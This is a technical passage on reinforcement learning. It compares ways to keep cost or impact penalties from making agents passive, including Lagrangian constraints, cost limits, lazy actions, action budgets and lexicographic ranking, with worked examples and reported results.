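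## Can limits or ranked goals replace a fixed penalty weight?

A designer can lower the weight of a penalty that has made an agent passive, but the new weight may not suit the next task. The corridor robot, five paces from a parcel worth 10, breaks even at a penalty of 2 per pace. The break-even penalty falls to 1 if the corridor is twice as long, and to 0.2 if the designer rescales the parcel's reward from 10 to 1. With the original corridor and reward, it is about 0.83 early in training, when the robot takes twelve paces to reach the parcel. A penalty curriculum helps at that stage, but the designer still has to choose the final weight.

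Some researchers avoid choosing a fixed penalty weight. They either set a minimum level of success or a maximum cost and let the algorithm find the weight, or they rank the goals.

### Setting a minimum level of success

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, train robots to use as little effort as possible while keeping the task reward above a minimum:

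minimise C subject to R ≥ R_min,

where C is the expected total cost and R is the expected task return. They combine the two in a *Lagrangian*, an expression that turns the limit into an adjustable reward:

L = μ(R − R_min) − C.

The agent changes its policy to raise L. Meanwhile, the algorithm changes the *multiplier* μ to lower L, without letting μ fall below zero:

μ ← max(0, μ + k(R_min − R)),

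where k is the step size. The multiplier therefore rises when the agent falls short of the minimum and falls when the agent exceeds it.

Suppose a robot's reward is its speed v, its effort cost is 10v², and it must reach 0.8 metres per second. For a given μ, the best speed is μ/20. If the robot learns that speed after every update, and k = 10, an idle robot speeds up as follows:

| | μ | Speed | Shortfall | Next change in μ |
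|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +8 |
| After one update | 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +4 |
| After two updates | 12 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +2 |
| After three updates | 14 | 0.7 | 0.1 | +1 |

The multiplier approaches 16 and the speed approaches 0.8. Dividing L by μ gives R − R_min − C/μ, so 1/μ acts as the penalty weight λ. This weight is infinite at the start, falls to 0.071 after three updates and approaches 0.0625. With a fixed weight, an idle robot can stay idle indefinitely, but here the weight keeps falling while the robot's reward is below R_min.

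Bohez and colleagues start with μ at its maximum, so effort counts for little until the agent can do the task. This resembles a penalty curriculum, except that the timing depends on the agent's performance. A similar idea is to penalize language-model agents only when the model can succeed unaided.

Raising μ makes the penalty less important but doesn't help the agent find a reward it has never received. If no policy can reach the minimum, μ climbs to its maximum and the agent ignores effort. This can happen in just part of a task. For example, a pendulum can't be upright while it is still swinging up. Bohez and colleagues suggest letting the minimum depend on the state.

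### A separate multiplier for each state

A robot could average 0.5 m/s by standing still half the time and running at 1 m/s the other half. To prevent this, Bohez and colleagues train a neural network to produce a separate multiplier for each state. The robot's expected discounted future reward must then reach the minimum from every state it visits. At γ = 0.99, a minimum of 0.5 m/s becomes a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The robot can still pause briefly if it soon makes up the distance.

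They tested this on a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg, on rough ground. With one multiplier for all states, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast during training. With separate multipliers, it stayed closer to the target speed and used slightly less power.

They also compared the method with fixed penalty weights. The robots with fixed weights earned no extra reward for exceeding the target speed, so they had no reason to waste power on going faster. These are averages over four trained robots:

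| Target speed | λ = 0.003 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.0003 | Minimum speed, adjustable multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0 m/s, 36 W | 0.09 m/s, 104 W | 0.17 m/s, 112 W | 0.11 m/s, 127 W |
| 0.3 m/s | 0 m/s, 50 W | 0.36 m/s, 155 W | 0.46 m/s, 213 W | 0.34 m/s, 90 W |
| 0.5 m/s | 0 m/s, 61 W | 0.63 m/s, 251 W | 0.63 m/s, 333 W | 0.55 m/s, 143 W |

At the two faster targets, the robots with adjustable multipliers used over 40% less power than those with λ = 0.001, though they also walked a little more slowly. At 0.1 m/s, they used more power than any of the three fixed-weight versions in the table. They also used more power at 0.1 m/s than at 0.3 m/s, so training evidently didn't find the most efficient slow gait.

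At λ = 0.003, the robot stood still at every target. With a target of 0.5 m/s, standing still scores about −0.18 (−0.003 × 61), while the gait learned with adjustable multipliers would score about 0.07 (0.5 − 0.003 × 143) under the same reward. The robot therefore missed a better policy, which suggests that learning failed. With a target of 0.1 m/s, standing still scores −0.11 and every gait in the table scores −0.2 or worse, so the weight itself seems too high.

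No single weight suited every speed either. When Bohez and colleagues trained one network to follow any target up to 0.5 m/s, λ = 0.001 worked well at 0.1 m/s but left the robot 0.1 m/s too slow at 0.5 m/s. With λ = 0.0003, the robot was almost exact at 0.5 m/s but 0.21 m/s too fast at 0.1 m/s. With adjustable multipliers, it stayed within 0.05 m/s of each target. But at a target of 0.6 m/s, outside the training range, it fell short of the minimum speed and its power use more than doubled.

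An agent trained this way has little reason to exceed the minimum task reward, so it will do too little if the designer sets that minimum too low. Compared with training on the task's original reward, a simulated humanoid that only had to stand earned the same task reward with an 80% lower effort penalty. When it had to walk, it moved more slowly, and its average task reward fell from 0.96 to 0.87, slightly below the minimum of 0.9.

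### Setting a maximum cost

Many researchers do the reverse and maximise reward subject to a limit on cost. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a limit on the expected total cost from a stricter limit on every step. Either limit can make an agent passive if it is too tight.

Suppose each pace in the corridor costs 1, so fetching the parcel costs 5:

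- If the average cost per episode must not exceed 4, the robot can fetch the parcel in 80% of episodes and stand still in the rest.
- If no episode may cost more than 4, it can never fetch the parcel and has no reason to move.
- If no step may cost more than 0.5, it can't move at all.

Here the multiplier applies to the cost, so it rises when the robot's cost exceeds the limit. A limit of 6 is loose enough for a skilled robot, but an untrained one that needs twelve paces exceeds it. The rising penalty may then stop the untrained robot from moving before it learns to walk straight. Once it is idle, its cost is below the limit and the multiplier falls, so it may get another chance to learn. But the limit doesn't require the robot to try, because staying idle also satisfies it.

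A designer can also enforce limits by replacing any forbidden action with the null action, as in an earlier method described by Theile and colleagues. If most of the actions the agent proposes are forbidden, it will be idle most of the time. Theile and colleagues instead train one network to generate the full range of permitted actions and a second to choose the best of them. In tests with a robot arm and a path-planning task, this worked better than the Lagrangian methods they tried. The agent will still do nothing when the null action is the only one permitted.

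### Deciding when to take control

Another approach separates the decision to act from the choice of action. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) adds a "lazy" action to a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. This action lets a *default policy* choose what to do at the current step, while every other action incurs a penalty λ. The default policy might drive a car or move at random, so the lazy action doesn't necessarily mean staying still.

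The best policy takes control in a state only if the *lazy-gap* exceeds λ:

lazy-gap = value of the best action − average value of the default policy's actions.

If the best action is worth 0.60 and the default's actions average 0.56, the gap is 0.04. The agent should take control at λ = 0.03 and defer at λ = 0.05.

Jacq and colleagues also prove how high λ can go before the agent should always defer. To find this limit, the designer calculates the gap in each state, assuming that the default policy will take every later step, and uses the largest gap. This calculation requires only the default policy, so the designer can do it before training the agent.

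This result can mislead, though, because the agent may never reach a state in which it should act. Suppose the corridor robot's default is to stand still. One pace from the parcel, the gap is 10, so the robot should act there at any λ below 10. But it starts five paces away, where it should stand still at any λ above 2. With λ between 2 and 10, it would never leave its starting position, so the designer also needs to check the states where the agent starts.

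In one experiment, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. An apple worth 0.1 offered an easier reward, but taking it ended the episode. The default policy was to move at random, and Jacq and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs for each cost:

| Cost of taking control | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | To go for the apple |
| 0.03 | To fetch the key and reach the treasure |
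| 0.05 | Never to take control |

The middle penalty helped because deferring kept the agent exploring. An action penalty usually discourages exploration, but here the unpenalized alternative was moving randomly instead of staying still. The usable range was still narrow, since a penalty of 0.05 was already too high.

At a penalty of 0.05, the agent probably failed because it hadn't learned the best policy. In a version without the apple, Jacq and colleagues calculated the best policy directly instead of learning it by trial and error. Under that policy, with the same penalty, the agent took control to pass between rooms and near the treasure. The apple changes the task somewhat, so the comparison isn't exact.

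### Learning when an action is worth its cost

Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, use two policies. One proposes an action, and the other decides whether to carry it out or take the null action. The second policy should approve the action only if

reward now − cost of acting + value of what follows

is at least as high as the return from doing nothing now and continuing from there.

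A separate yes-or-no decision about whether to act mainly prevents agents from acting too much. Suppose any nonzero force incurs a fixed penalty of 0.1. A policy that draws its forces from a continuous range will almost never choose exactly zero, so it accumulates a penalty of about 100 over 1,000 steps, even if most of the forces are tiny. The separate decision makes zero force easy to choose.

Mguni and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land softly between two flags, with a fixed cost added for each action. They averaged the final scores over six random seeds:

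| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Separate decision trained with soft actor-critic, actions with PPO | 98.0 |
| Soft actor-critic alone | 61.2 |
| Both parts trained with PPO | 58.8 |
| PPO alone | 49.8 |

The separate decision improved on plain PPO in both versions, but by much less when PPO trained both parts, so the choice of algorithm explains much of the result. The scores combine the landing reward with the penalties for acting, so they don't show how often the spacecraft landed.

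An easy null action can be a disadvantage when rewards are rare, as it was for Seyde and colleagues' bang-off-bang policies. Lunar Lander rewards the agent for getting closer to the pad, so the agent gets useful feedback long before it first lands.

In another test, Mguni and colleagues penalised a car for driving too slowly in three zones of a road, with a different penalty in each. As they raised the fixed cost of accelerating or braking, the car concentrated its actions on the zone with the largest penalty. A designer would want this if the cost were real, because the car gave up the least valuable actions first.

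### Giving the agent a budget of actions

Mguni and colleagues also describe a version that allows at most n actions per episode. They add to the state the number of actions left, z, which starts at n and drops by one each time the agent acts. If z falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty instead of its usual reward. Because the policy can depend on z, the agent can act freely when it has many actions left and save the last few for when they matter most.

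Actions within the budget need no penalty. A robot in a corridor with five moves should fetch the parcel whether the reward is 10 or 0.1, because unused moves have no value. With four moves it can't reach the parcel, so standing still is as good as moving.

A budget that is just large enough can still make learning difficult. An untrained robot that chooses between forward and back at random would have to choose forward five times in a row, which happens on average once in 32 attempts. A designer could start with a larger budget and reduce it as the robot improves.

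### Ranking low impact against the task

Designers of low-impact agents can also keep the task reward and the impact separate and rank them. *Lexicographic* ranking works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines it as maximising the first reward, then maximising the second without giving up any of the first, and so on.

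Suppose a robot in a room with a vase has three options:

| Option | Impact | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Walk round the vase | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Walk through the vase | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Neither ranking of the two goals gives the behaviour the designer wants. If low impact comes first, the robot stands still even when the task carries a reward of a million, while a robot that puts the task first breaks the vase to gain 0.1 more reward.

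A *threshold* allows the robot some impact. If the designer accepts any impact up to 0.2, the robot can stand still or walk round the vase, and it chooses the one with more task reward. Any threshold from 0.1 to just below 0.6 gives the same result, even if the designer later multiplies the task reward by 100. A threshold of 0.05 would rule out walking round the vase, so the robot would stand still again.

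A limit on impact can also work where no penalty weight does. In the two-route example with an unavoidable impact of 0.2 per step, the short route had a task reward of 1.0 and an impact of 1.3, while the safe route had 0.9 and 1.2. No weight made the robot take the safe route, but a limit of 1.25 per episode would make it do so.

The limit has to apply to each episode. Suppose the designer asks for the lowest average impact with an average task reward of at least 0.9. The robot can take the short route in 90% of episodes and stand still in the rest. This gives an average impact of 1.17, lower than the safe route's 1.2, so the robot chooses it and still breaks the vase in 90% of episodes.

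### Potential-based impact and noisy estimates

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tested several action-selection rules based on lexicographic ranking. They compared agents using these rules with an ordinary Q-learning agent, and judged the agents by a hidden performance score like Leike and colleagues'.

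Their agents calculate impact from the observed state of the environment, using a potential. Naiff and Goel describe how a measure of this kind can work. If d is the distance from the baseline, the impact of a step is

γ × d after the step − d before the step.

At γ = 1, pushing a crate one square out of place has an impact of 1 and pushing it back has an impact of −1, so the total is zero however long the crate was out of place. If the agent leaves the crate there, the total is 1. An agent can therefore move things out of its way and put them back without a lasting penalty, which should make inaction less attractive than under a penalty on every step.

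This measure keeps the final distance, which is the damage the agent leaves behind, so unlike the reward shaping of Ng and colleagues, it can change which policy is best.

Vamplew and colleagues also found a previously unreported problem when agents combine such selection rules with noisy value estimates. Noise could, for example, lead an agent to estimate an impact of 0.100 for one route and 0.101 for another when their true impacts are equal. A strict ranking would then pick the first route even if the second earns far more task reward. With a threshold of 0.12, an agent whose estimates for a safe route vary between 0.08 and 0.14 might keep switching between walking and standing still.

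### Low impact among other safety goals

Nayebi's 2025 design for agents that accept correction ranks low impact fourth of five goals, after deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible and telling the truth, but ahead of the task reward. The task reward is capped, and large gaps between the goals' weights enforce the order.

If the task reward is at most 1 and impact has a weight of 10, any action with an impact above 0.1 scores below zero. Walking round the vase would score 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1, so the robot would stand still. A ranking like this is useful only if the impact measure scores ordinary actions very close to zero.

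### What the designer has to specify

Each method replaces the penalty weight with a different choice, or adds another choice to it:

| Method | What the designer chooses | When the agent may still do too little |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight | How much task reward a unit of cost is worth | The weight is too high, or the learner meets penalties before rewards |
| Minimum success | An acceptable level of success | The minimum is too low, or the learner never finds the reward |
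| Maximum cost | An acceptable level of cost | The task costs more than the limit |
| Lazy action | A default policy and the cost of taking control | The cost is too high and the default policy does the task badly |
| Separate decision to act | The cost of each action | The cost is too high, or rewards are rare |
| Action budget | The number of actions | The task needs more actions, or a beginner wastes them |
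| Ranked goals | The order, and usually a threshold | Low impact comes first and the threshold is too strict |

The best choice depends on what the designer already knows. If the owner pays a known price for electricity, a fixed weight can express it directly. A budget suits a battery with a fixed capacity, and a minimum success rate suits a promise to deliver 95% of parcels. Designers can check these figures against the real task before training. A threshold for impact is much harder to choose, because few people could say whether a relative reachability of 0.2 means a scratched table or a ruined house.
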